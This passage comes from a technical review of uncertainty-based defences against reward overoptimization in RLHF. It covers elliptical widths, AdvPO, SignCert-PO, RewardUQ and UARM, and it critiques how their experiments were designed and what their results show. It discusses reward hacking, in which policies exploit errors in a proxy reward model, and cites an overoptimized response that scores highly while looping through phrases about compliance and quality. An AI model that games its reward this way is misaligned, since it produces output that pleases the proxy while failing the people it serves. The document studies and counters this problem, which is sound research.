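Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison using the disagreement among three 3B reward models and among three 7B ones. The 3B ensemble has 9 billion parameters in total, roughly comparable to the single 7B model used to compute the width. Its disagreement followed the gap less closely than the width did, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily with the gap. Five 3B models did no better on TL;DR. The researchers suspect that 3B models are too small to learn the preferences well. They included the 7B ensemble only for completeness, since it takes far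 more computation, and they claim an advantage for the width only over the 3B ensemble.

Part of that advantage may come from the experiment's design. The policy trained against the 7B proxy, so it found text that the 7B proxy overrates, and the gap on the plots is the 7B proxy's error. The 3B models have different pretrained weights, from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA. If they all correctly gave a response a low score, their disagreement would be small, and this would look like a failure on the plot. In an actual ensemble method, the policy trains against the ensemble's average, and the disagreement has to predict the error in that average. A fairer test would compare each uncertainty estimate with the error of the reward it comes from.

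The Gaussian process did about as well as the width on HH but worse on TL;DR. There its uncertainty climbed between steps 100 and 500, when gold and proxy rewards still agreed, and then tended to level off, as one would expect from a variance with a ceiling. The early climb may be due to a lack of data. Zhang and colleagues built the Gaussian process from 2,000 randomly chosen training points, under 3% of the training comparisons for HH, while $M_D$ includes all of them. With so few points, a response can get a high uncertainty even when the full dataset contains many like it. The two methods differ both in their formulas and in how much data they use, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

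It is also debatable whether the early rise in the Gaussian process's uncertainty was a mistake. An error bound limits how wrong a reward could be, so a reward with a wide bound can still be right. Zhang and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be small while the two rewards agree, but a policy that has moved into unfamiliar text and happens to be improving should have high uncertainty and low error. The real objection to the Gaussian process is practical, because a penalty based on it would have held the policy back while it was still improving.

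### Problems with the measured gap

The plots contain no correlation coefficients. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty to lie between 0 and 1 because the methods use different units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not how much the uncertainties changed. If the rescaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, a width that rises from 0.200 to 0.202 looks the same as one that rises from 0.2 to 2. With the largest penalty coefficient they tried, 3.9, the first increase would lower a response's reward by less than 0.01 points and the second by about 7.

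The gap is also hard to interpret, because each reward model has an arbitrary zero. If two responses have gold rewards of 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 2 and 6, the gaps are 1 and 3, so the second response has the larger error. Subtracting 5 from both proxy rewards changes the gaps to 4 and 2, so the first response then has the larger error.

The scales also differ, because the 30% flip shrinks the reward gaps that the proxy can learn. Zhang and colleagues don't describe aligning the two scales before taking the difference. Alignment matters a good deal for deciding which of two similar responses has the larger error. It matters less late in training, once the proxy reward is climbing and the gold reward is falling, because the direction of those trends doesn't depend on the zero point.

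### Trends over training and ranking within a batch

Many quantities rise during a PPO run with no KL penalty, including the KL divergence and often response length. The step number also rises steadily, so it would correlate strongly with the gap between gold and proxy reward in the later part of training. But it would not work as an uncertainty penalty, because it is the same for every response in a batch.

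A per-response penalty works by changing how responses compare with one another. In best-of-n, subtracting 2 points from every candidate leaves the winner unchanged. In PPO, the value function learns to expect the lower reward, and the advantages end up roughly where they were. So the width has to identify, among responses that the same policy writes at the same stage, the ones that the proxy overrates most. A shared trend over training doesn't establish this, as an invented example with two responses from each of three checkpoints shows:

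| Checkpoint | Response | Width | Gap between gold and proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Early | B | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Middle | C | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| Middle | D | 0.38 | 3.5 |
| Late | E | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| Late | F | 0.58 | 5.5 |

Across all six responses, the correlation between width and gap is 0.91. Within each checkpoint, however, it is −1, so a penalty would subtract more reward from the response with the smaller error.

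There is no particular reason to think the real data look like this, but the plots of width against gap combine responses from throughout training, so they mix differences between stages with differences between responses at the same stage. A rank correlation between width and gap at each of the 150 checkpoints, preferably across responses to the same prompt, would have answered the question, and it could have been calculated from the saved responses.

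Developers can still use the trend to decide when to stop training, without needing a gold model. If the average width starts to climb, the policy is probably leaving the region that the preference data cover. When choosing checkpoints from their AdvPO runs on human preferences, Zhang and colleagues avoided those where uncertainty kept increasing.

### Three properties of an uncertainty estimate

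An uncertainty estimate can be good in one respect and poor in another, and the available tests measure different things.

Calibration concerns the size of the uncertainty estimate. Intervals that are supposed to contain the true reward 90% of the time should do so. An interval of plus or minus 2 points around every reward could meet this standard on average without showing which rewards are less accurate. Used as a penalty, it would have no effect because it would lower every reward equally. Multiplying every width by 10 ruins calibration but doesn't change how the responses rank by width. Zhang and colleagues' comparison rescales the widths to the range from 0 to 1, so it doesn't test calibration.

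The width ranks errors correctly if responses with larger widths have larger errors, regardless of how much larger. Even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee a good penalty, because the width is the same whether the proxy overrates or underrates a response. Suppose one response has proxy reward 4, gold reward 5 and width 1, and another has proxy and gold rewards of 3.5 and width 0. The width ranks the two errors correctly, but with a penalty coefficient of 1, the first response drops to 3 and loses to the second, although its gold reward is 1.5 higher.

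Optimization makes this case less common, since a policy optimized for high proxy reward will mostly produce responses that the proxy overrates. How much less common depends on the policy, the proxy and the coefficient, so the width's usefulness as a penalty has to be tested through policy training or best-of-n selection. In the simulated setup above, gold reward stayed high with AdvPO but declined with PPO. However, AdvPO also uses reference responses, so the result can't be attributed to the width alone.

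### The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*

*RewardUQ* is the closest thing to an independent benchmark of the width. It includes a Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer Laplace method on frozen embeddings. The benchmark omits the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ from $H$ to save computation, so $H$ becomes the difference matrix $M_\Delta$ with an adjustable ridge. The results therefore test the width from embedding differences, not the width from the $M_D$ that Zhang and colleagues use. Freezing the embeddings makes the reward model linear in fixed features, which the theory assumes and full fine-tuning violates.

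The Bayesian head competes with three other methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on the same frozen embeddings;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the whole network cheaply;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the final embedding 20 times and measures how much the reward varies. Here the reward comes from a policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

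The developers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. They repeated the training on two more datasets, with 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The underlying networks were either general Qwen 3 language models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork reward models, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

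For the main metric, a model counts as confident about a pair if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With $a$ for its accuracy, $CT$ for the share of all pairs where it is confident and right, and $CF$ for the share where it is confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_{0.2} = \frac{CT}{a+0.2(1-a)} - \frac{CF}{(1-a)+0.2a}$$

The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The benchmark's developers declined to recommend one method over the rest. The starting network mattered more than the uncertainty method. On general Qwen 3 models, both methods with frozen embeddings did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which adapt the network itself. The frozen-embedding methods did much better on the Skywork models. A proxy like the one in the simulated test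 is closer to the Skywork models because all its weights are tuned on preferences, though with far less preference data.

*RewardUQ* plots the ranking scores but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the Bayesian head's lead is unclear. The score also mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs, with $CT = 0.5$ and $CF = 0.05$. It is confident on 62.5% of the pairs it gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong, so its uncertainty is informative, and it scores 0.46. Without an uncertainty estimate, it would count as confident on every pair and score 0.40. A second model with 90% accuracy and no uncertainty estimate would score 0.62. A high rank may reflect a better reward head as much as a better width.

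Calibration hardly distinguished the four methods. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies, stayed below 0.1 for all of them in the detailed results for the 0.6B and 4B Qwen models. A similar error for the upper and lower bounds stayed below 0.01. This is weak evidence that the bounds are useful, because the error counts only the amount by which observed frequencies fall outside them, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have an error of zero.

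The scale of the Bayesian intervals also has little theoretical basis. The omitted weights are at most 0.25, so omitting them at least halves the widths in well-covered directions. The benchmark then extends each Bayesian interval by only half a width on either side of the reward, but uses two standard deviations for dropout and the ensemble of small heads.

RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, none of which came from a policy optimized against the reward model being evaluated. The benchmark omits reinforcement learning on the grounds that PPO adds too many other influences to isolate the quality of an uncertainty estimate. That is reasonable for comparing estimators, but a static benchmark doesn't reproduce the way an overoptimized policy selects for its reward model's errors.

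### The baselines in UARM

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a cleaner measure of how well uncertainty ranks errors. Their method, UARM, trains a reward model to predict a range of quantiles for a response's rating, then adjusts the resulting interval on held-out data so that it contains the true rating 90% of the time. To compare methods, they sort the test responses by uncertainty, keep the least uncertain half, and measure how far the predicted ratings are from the true ones. If the uncertainty ranks errors well, this half should have small errors. For the baseline without an uncertainty estimate, they keep a random half.

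They used three datasets with numerical ratings: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Each cell gives the mean squared error on the retained half, followed by $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 / 0.357 | 1.481 / 0.563 | 0.173 / 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 / 0.369 | 0.949 / 0.607 | 0.073 / 0.863 |
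| Deep ensemble | 0.433 / 0.395 | 0.473 / 0.632 | 0.110 / 0.881 |
| UARM | 0.387 / 0.543 | 0.383 / 0.794 | 0.013 / 0.985 |

The ensemble's retained half has 29% to 68% less squared error than a random half, which suggests that disagreement helps identify unreliable scores. Some of the difference may come from better predictions overall, since each method trains its own predictor and Pan and colleagues don't report the predictors' errors on the full test set.

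The two measures can also disagree. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropout has a lower squared error than the ensemble but also a lower $R^2$. Dividing the squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the true ratings in each half, about 0.53 for dropout and 0.92 for the ensemble. Dropout kept responses whose ratings vary less, which makes a low squared error easier to achieve.

None of these numbers is for an elliptical width. Pan and colleagues list one related method among their baselines, variational Bayesian last layers, but their results table has no row for it. That method learns a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer. UARM's lead over ensembles is therefore not evidence that it would do better or worse than last-layer methods.

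The test would probably be a poor one for the width anyway. The test responses come from the same datasets as the training responses, so few of them should be unfamiliar, and much of the remaining error is likely to come from noisy or ambiguous ratings. UARM's quantiles can learn where ratings are noisy, but the width can't, because it is computed without labels. Neither a width nor an ensemble can reliably detect a bias that runs through the preference data. Pan and colleagues report no policy training, and they warn that UARM's intervals may become unreliable if the policy moves far from the data used to calibrate them.

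## Adversarial policy optimization

A per-response penalty lowers each response's reward as if the reward head had the error that most overrates that response. But the reward model has only one head, and an error that overrates one response may underrate another. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which finds the single head that is worst for the policy as a whole and trains the policy on that head's rewards.

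### Finding the worst head

The candidates are all the heads $\phi$ in the confidence ellipsoid, those within distance $b$ of the fitted head $\hat\phi$. For each candidate, AdvPO takes the policy's average reward and subtracts the average reward of a set of reference responses to the same prompts. The policy maximizes the lowest value that any candidate gives:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_{M_D}\le b}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_{\text{ref}}}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

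Any acceptable answer can serve as a reference. Zhang and colleagues used the preferred response in the dataset for their simulated runs, and they suggest responses from the fine-tuned starting model as an alternative.

Because the reward is linear in the head, the first two terms depend on the policy only through the gap between two mean embeddings:

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[e(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_{\text{ref}}}[e(x,y_{\text{ref}})]$$

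The inner problem is then to minimize $g^\top\phi$ over the ellipsoid. With a multiplier $\mu>0$ for the constraint, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\mu)=g^\top\phi+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big(\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_{M_D}^2-b^2\Big)$$

Setting its gradient in $\phi$ to zero gives $\phi=\hat\phi-\frac1\mu M_D^{-1}g$. A linear function reaches its minimum on the surface of the ellipsoid, so the distance from $\hat\phi$ must be exactly $b$, which fixes $\mu=\|g\|/b$. Here and below, $\|g\|$ stands for $\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1}g}$, the elliptical-width formula applied to $g$. The worst head is

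$$\phi_{\text{worst}}=\hat\phi-b\,\frac{M_D^{-1}g}{\|g\|}$$

and under this head the policy's advantage over the references is $g^\top\hat\phi-b\|g\|$. PPO needs a reward for each response, so AdvPO gives it

$$r_{\text{AdvPO}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-b\,\frac{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}g}{\|g\|}$$

minus the same expression for the reference response. The worst head depends on the policy through $g$, but PPO can treat it as fixed within an update, because the derivative of $b\|g\|$ with respect to $g$ is exactly $b\,M_D^{-1}g/\|g\|$. AdvPO is therefore ordinary PPO with a reward head that moves as the policy moves.

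Suppose $M_D=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, $b=1$, the fitted head is $(1,1)$ and $g=(0.5,0.5)$. The policy has moved equally far from the references along both axes, and its advantage under the fitted head is 1 point. Here $M_D^{-1}g=(0.005,0.5)$ and $\|g\|_{M_D^{-1}}=\sqrt{0.2525}\approx0.5025$, so the worst head is about $(0.99,0.005)$. Under that head, the advantage drops to about 0.50. The policy loses nearly all of its gain along the second axis, which the data cover thinly, but only about 1% of its gain along the well-covered first axis.

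| Embedding | Width | Fitted reward | With per-response penalty | With worst head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| $(0,2)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $(0,-2)$ | 2 | −2 | −4 | −0.01 |

In the last row, AdvPO raises the response's reward even though its width is large, because the response lies on the opposite side from the policy's drift. AdvPO penalizes further movement in the direction the policy has already taken, rather than unfamiliar text itself.

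### Less pessimism, and responses that cancel

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than a per-response penalty. Write $d=e(x,y)-e(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ for a response's deviation from its reference, so that $g$ is the average of $d$. AdvPO subtracts $b\,\|\mathbb{E}[d]\|$ from the policy's average reward. A per-response penalty on the same deviations subtracts $b\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|$. By the triangle inequality, the length of a weighted average of two vectors is at most the weighted average of their lengths, so length is a convex function. Jensen's inequality extends this to any distribution:

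$$\|\mathbb{E}[d]\|\le\mathbb{E}\|d\|$$

The two sides are equal only if every deviation points in the same direction.

The proof compares penalties on the same vectors, but the per-response penalty in Zhang and colleagues' experiments uses the width of $e(x,y)$ with no reference subtracted, so the inequality doesn't cover that comparison. If $M_D$ is the identity, every policy response is at $(1,0)$, and every reference is at $(-1,0)$, then AdvPO subtracts $2b$ and the ordinary per-response penalty subtracts only $b$. Real references are unlikely to be in such a poorly covered region, so the conclusion probably holds in practice.

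AdvPO is less pessimistic than a per-response penalty, most clearly when deviations cancel. With the same $M_D$, $b$ and fitted head, suppose half the responses deviate from their references by $(0,2)$ and half by $(0,-2)$, so the average deviation is $g=0$. A per-response penalty subtracts 2 points from every response, while AdvPO subtracts nothing. The formula for the worst head becomes zero divided by zero because every head gives this policy an average advantage of zero, so none is worse than another.

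Under the linear model, AdvPO is correct about the policy's average reward. Any error in the second weight overrates one half of the responses by exactly as much as it underrates the other half, so the average has no uncertainty. The 2-point penalty guards against a head whose second weight is wrong in both directions at once.

However, PPO won't stay at this balance point. The fitted head scores the $(0,2)$ responses 4 points above the others, so PPO starts to increase their share. Once that share exceeds one half, $g$ points along the second axis and the worst head becomes $(1,0)$. The size of the excess doesn't matter because the formula divides by $\|g\|$. Under this head the 4-point gap vanishes, and increasing the share further earns no more reward. If the fitted weight on that axis were 3, the worst head would still leave it at 2 and the share would keep growing. Along a single axis,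 AdvPO therefore works like a threshold that lets the policy drift only where the fitted weight is larger than the error the ellipsoid allows.

Dividing by $\|g\|$ also means that a small $g$ still produces a full-sized correction. This matters early in training if $g$ comes from one batch. Suppose 64 responses deviate from their references by the same width $u$, in mutually orthogonal directions. Then $\|g\|=u/8$, and the correction lowers each response's advantage over its reference by $bu/8$. At that stage, AdvPO is a per-response penalty at one-eighth strength, and it becomes a shared correction only when the responses start to deviate in similar directions.

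The cancellation depends on the true reward being linear in the embedding. If two kinds of strange text happen to have embeddings in opposite directions, the reward model may overrate both, for instance because it computes poor embeddings for each. A per-response width would be large for both kinds, but AdvPO averages the embeddings before computing the width, so the two would cancel and leave no penalty. This averaging makes the width less effective at detecting novel text.

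### What the reference responses do

Zhang and colleagues added the references to keep AdvPO from becoming too pessimistic. The expansion of $g^\top M_D^{-1}g$ contains the term $-2\,z_\pi^\top M_D^{-1}z_{\text{ref}}$, where $z_\pi$ and $z_{\text{ref}}$ are the mean embeddings of the policy and the references, so the penalty shrinks as the two embeddings align. They argue that this pulls the policy in a good direction as long as the references have a positive true reward on average. That condition is hard to use because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point.

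Leaving aside the KL term, the best policy under the max-min objective has a true average reward no lower than the references' if the true head is in the ellipsoid. A policy whose mean embedding equals that of the references has $g=0$, so its advantage is zero under every head. The best policy's worst-case advantage over the ellipsoid must therefore be at least zero.

The references should hardly change the worst head when they come from the reward model's own training data. The sum in $M_D$ includes all $N$ preferred responses, so their mean embedding has a width below $1/\sqrt N$, which is under 0.0045 for 50,000 comparisons. Once the policy's mean embedding reaches a width of 0.1, subtracting the references changes $\|g\|$ by less than 5%.

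Nor should they change what PPO is aiming for, since subtracting a reference's reward lowers the reward of every response to that prompt equally.

The remaining possible effects of the references are practical. Pairing each response with a reference for the same prompt removes some noise from both the reward and an estimate of $g$. The reward's scale may matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, a common step in PPO, slowed learning badly, so they removed it. They then noticed that subtracting from the reward acted like a lower learning rate, so they restored the original scale by multiplying the result by the ratio of the running mean before subtraction to the running mean after it. If the average reward is 4 before subtraction and 0.5 after, that ratio is 8, and a 1-point gap between two responses becomes an 8-point gap. The KL coefficient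 stays at 0.05, so the effect is equivalent to cutting it to about 0.006. The ratio also depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. A benefit from the references could therefore come partly from a stronger reward signal.

### The shared-correction objection

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to the feature that Zhang and colleagues consider AdvPO's strength. They analyse a worst-case head that every response shares, taken from an ordinary ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the fitted head, and show that the policy gradient becomes

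$$\nabla J_{\text{global}}=\nabla J-\epsilon\,\nabla\big\|\mathbb{E}[e(x,y)]\big\|_2$$

The last term has the same direction for all responses. The researchers conclude that a response with a secure ranking receives the same penalty as one whose ranking would reverse after a tiny change to the reward model.

Taken literally, this is too strong. Differentiating the last term gives each response a correction proportional to its embedding's component along the mean embedding, so the corrections differ between responses. In the example above, AdvPO subtracts 0.02 points from the response at $(2,0)$ and 1.99 from the one at $(0,2)$. Their formula also describes a weaker method than AdvPO, because it has no references and its ball is equally wide in all directions, whereas the ellipsoid from $M_D$ is wide only in directions where training data are sparse.

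A narrower version of the objection is valid. Suppose the example has a third axis, as thinly covered as the second, so that $M_D=\mathrm{diag}(100,1,1)$ and $g=(0.5,0.5,0)$. A response at $(0,0,2)$ has a width of 2, but its correction is zero because the policy has not yet drifted along the third axis. If the reward model overrates that response, PPO will reinforce it with no correction from AdvPO until such responses are common enough to shift the policy's average output and change $g$.

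Ono and colleagues illustrate their point with a toy problem with eight actions and six features. The learned and true heads both give three of the features a weight of 1. For the other three, the learned weight is 0.4 and the true weight is −0.1. Two actions use only those last three features, and the learned head ranks them highest although they are bad. Training without a penalty settled on these two actions. The shared penalty helped only partly, even at the best of 20 strengths, because it also suppressed good actions.

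This penalty lacked AdvPO's data matrix, which could distinguish the two groups of features. Suppose training data covered the three agreed features 100 times as heavily as the others, with $M_D=\mathrm{diag}(100,100,100,1,1,1)$ and $b=1$. If the policy drifted equally along the three poorly covered features, the worst head would lower each of their weights by $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, from 0.4 to about −0.18. The policy would no longer favor the bad actions, and the agreed features would keep their weights of 1. The toy result is evidence against a shared penalty that ignores data coverage, but it provides little evidence about AdvPO.

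Their alternative, SignCert-PO, uses a separate worst case for each response. It builds on Dr.GRPO, a training method that replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage $A_j$ is its reward minus that average, and its sign decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. With $\bar e$ for the group's mean embedding, the smallest change to the head that can flip the sign is

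$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|e_j-\bar e\|_2}$$

and SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose one response has an advantage of 2 and lies 4 units from the group mean, and another has an advantage of 1 and lies 1 unit away. Their radii are 0.5 and 1. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the first advantage drops to zero and the second to 0.5. Responses with a radius below $\epsilon$ have their advantages reversed.

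SignCert-PO needs no training data, which helps developers who use someone else's reward model, but it also ignores what the data cover. Ono and colleagues show that the two ideas can be combined by replacing the ball with the ellipsoid from the last-layer Laplace matrix $H$, which is built from embedding differences. They do not test this version.

Ono and colleagues also concede that, by Jensen's inequality, their approach is more conservative than a shared worst case, since it guards against a combination of errors that no single head could make. Zhang and colleagues have the better argument about how uncertain a policy's average reward is, but Ono and colleagues have the better one about which responses to reinforce in the next update, because PPO acts on individual responses. In Ono and colleagues' gold-reward tests, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than AdvPO in all six settings. The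 two methods also differ in their references, data matrix and tuning, so these results don't settle whether AdvPO did worse because it shares the correction.

### Tuning and the gold-reward curves

The radius $b$ determines how much AdvPO lowers the reward. If it is too small, the true head may lie outside the ellipsoid. With too large a radius, the worst head removes real improvements along with false ones. Zhang and colleagues tried $b^2$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 15. Among those that kept the average uncertainty stable late in training, they looked for the one with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts. Developers can apply this rule without a gold model because it relies on the proxy reward.

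Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO, so they wrote their own. They tried the same four values of $b$ but chose among them by gold win rate, as they did for every method's settings. A developer would not have the gold win rate in practice. These values also may not suit another reward model, because $b$ is in units of reward.

In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (the NeurIPS version of their paper), Zhang, Ton and colleagues compare AdvPO with PPO in their simulated setup. On both HH and TL;DR, the gold reward declined with PPO but stayed high with AdvPO, and the AdvPO policy's KL divergence from its starting point stayed small. These runs had no KL penalty, so only the uncertainty correction constrained the policy.

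That is good evidence that the correction prevents the collapse, but weaker evidence that AdvPO produces a better policy than a simpler defence would. Stopping PPO at its peak also avoids the decline, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that AdvPO's gold reward exceeds that peak. A KL penalty would also have kept the policy close to its starting point. The curves compare only PPO without references and AdvPO with them, so they can't show how a per-response penalty or PPO with references would have done.

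The average width of the policy's responses stayed stable with AdvPO and rose substantially with PPO. Zhang and colleagues present this as further evidence that AdvPO works, but their tuning rule selects $b$ for this stability, so the result is partly due to the tuning. It does show that one of the four values of $b$ could keep the width stable.

In the runs on human preferences, PPO and AdvPO also used different rules for choosing a checkpoint. PPO used the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, as both methods did in the simulated runs. AdvPO used a checkpoint with high validation reward whose uncertainty was not steadily increasing. The proxy reward keeps rising under overoptimization, so PPO's rule tends to select a late checkpoint, possibly one after quality peaked. AdvPO's rule includes a form of early stopping, so some of its lead over PPO may come from choosing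 better checkpoints. Applying the same rule to PPO would have controlled for this with little extra work, since the rule needs only the reward model's embeddings and $M_D$.

### Results on human preferences

For the main evaluation, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human annotators compared the policies' responses on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. AdvPO faced eight opponents:

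- PPO, and PPO with reference responses but no uncertainty correction;
- the per-response penalty with the elliptical width;
- an ensemble penalty from three 3B reward models, the same penalty with reference responses, and one from three 7B models;
- an ensemble penalty from five LoRA reward models;
- AdvPO without reference responses.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won, tied and lost, and its margin (wins minus losses). The $p$-values are from two-sided sign tests calculated from these percentages. A sign test drops the ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining prompts at least as unevenly.

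| AdvPO against | HH: win / tie / loss | Margin | $p$ | TL;DR: win / tie / loss | Margin | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | +11.0 | 0.04 | 75 / 7 / 18 | +57 | <0.001 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | +10.5 | 0.07 | 55 / 6 / 39 | +16 | 0.12 |
| Per-response width penalty | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | +11.5 | 0.045 | 67 / 3 / 30 | +37 | <0.001 |
| LoRA ensemble | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | +46.5 | <0.001 | 84 / 0 / 16 | +68 | <0.001 |
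| 3B ensemble | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | +12.5 | 0.047 | 77 / 3 / 20 | +57 | <0.001 |
| 3B ensemble with references | 38.0 / 40.5 / 21.5 | +16.5 | 0.003 | 76 / 5 / 19 | +57 | <0.001 |
| 7B ensemble | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | +7.4 | 0.17 | 60 / 7 / 33 | +27 | 0.007 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | +6.0 | 0.34 | 74 / 9 / 17 | +57 | <0.001 |

The paper reports the HH margin over PPO with references as 10.0, but its percentages give 10.5. The HH percentages for the 7B ensemble don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 200. The $p$-value of 0.17 assumes about 59 wins and 44 losses, and would be larger with a smaller sample.

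AdvPO won more often than it lost in all 16 comparisons. Most of the TL;DR results are too lopsided to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. The margins on HH are smaller, and three of the five p-values below 0.05 are only just below it, which is weak support when 16 tests are run together. The sign tests also don't account for variation between training runs. Training again with a different random seed could produce a better or worse policy, and testing on more prompts would not measure that variation.

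### How much comes from the references

On TL;DR, AdvPO leads PPO by 57 points, PPO with references by 16, and AdvPO without references by 57. On HH, the corresponding leads are 11, 10.5 and 6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the quality of the references, which are good on TL;DR and uneven on HH.

An earlier version of the paper includes a more direct test, dropped from the final version, in which Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO without references to plain PPO. AdvPO won by 7 points on HH (36 to 29, $p=0.25$) and by 6 on TL;DR (45 to 39, $p=0.59$). Even pooling the prompts from both datasets gives 117 wins to 97 losses ($p=0.19$), so there is little evidence that AdvPO without references improves on PPO.

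The comparison is more favourable to AdvPO when both methods use references. Pooled over the two datasets, AdvPO won 126 times and lost 89 times against PPO with references ($p \approx 0.014$). The worst-head correction seems to contribute roughly 10 to 15 points here, if the difference in checkpoint rules doesn't explain the gain. On TL;DR, most of the 57-point lead over PPO must come from something other than this correction.

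In theory, the references should barely affect either PPO's objective or the worst head, although they are the obvious candidate explanation. Less noise and the rescaled reward are more plausible explanations than better handling of uncertainty. Oddly, references also had no visible effect on the 3B ensemble, which lost to AdvPO by 57 points on TL;DR with or without them. Perhaps the 3B reward models were too inaccurate on TL;DR for anything else to matter. Comparing PPO with and without references, using the same reward scale and checkpoint rule, would have tested their effect directly.

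The references also confound the test of less pessimism, because only AdvPO had them when it led the per-response width penalty by 11.5 points on HH and 37 on TL;DR. The paper's earlier version compares AdvPO without references to the per-response penalty, with the same kind of width in both. AdvPO led by 6 points on HH ($p=0.28$) and 7 on TL;DR ($p=0.54$). But in the same table, the per-response penalty beats PPO by 43.6 points on TL;DR, while AdvPO without references beats PPO by only 6. The final version lowers the 43.6 to 20. Zhang and colleagues' results are too unstable to show whether one shared correction trains a better policy than a separate penalty on each response.

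## Best-of-n selection with an uncertainty penalty

With an uncertainty penalty, best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest penalized reward:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{i\le n}\big[\hat r(x,y_i)-\gamma\,U(x,y_i)\big]$$

Best-of-n selection never changes the language model's weights, so the penalty does not have to limit drift. It also has no value function, KL coefficient or checkpoint rule to confound a comparison between two penalties, and it optimizes against the reward model less strongly than PPO does. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows a response written after extreme overoptimization by reinforcement learning. The response loops through phrases about compliance and quality, and has a proxy reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9. A fixed model would almost never write such a text, so it would rarely be among the responses available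 to best-of-n.

All $n$ candidates answer the same prompt, so the penalty helps only if the width separates good responses to that prompt from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' plots of width against reward error do not show whether it does.

With a larger $n$, the candidates are more likely to include rare responses that the reward model badly overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's quality by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ over the generator's responses. This average can be small even when the errors on rare responses are large. If one kind of response has probability $p$, the reward model's error on it can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$ without pushing the mean squared error above $\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $p = 0.001$, that is almost 16 points. Ten candidates include such a response 1% of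 the time, and 1,000 candidates include one 63% of the time. If the reward model overrates it by 16 points, best-of-n will almost certainly select it whenever it appears.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse once $n$ passes a threshold. They also prove that any method using only sampled responses, their probabilities and their rewards will, in some cases, fall short of a better policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ measures how much more probable the better policy makes its responses than the generator does. At $C = 16$, the smallest value the result covers, the shortfall is at least $\varepsilon$. This limit doesn't apply to an elliptical width, because it also uses the embeddings of the reward model's training data.

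### How the coefficient changes the choice

Suppose the generator writes three candidates, A, B and C. The last three columns give their penalized rewards for three values of the penalty coefficient.

| Candidate | Reward | Width | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| B | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

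Without a penalty, the system returns B. With $\gamma = 1$ it returns A, and with $\gamma = 2$ it returns C, which has the lowest reward of the three. The choice changes from B to A at $\gamma = 0.75$, where the extra penalty on B's width equals its 0.6-point lead over A. It changes from A to C at $\gamma = 1.5$.

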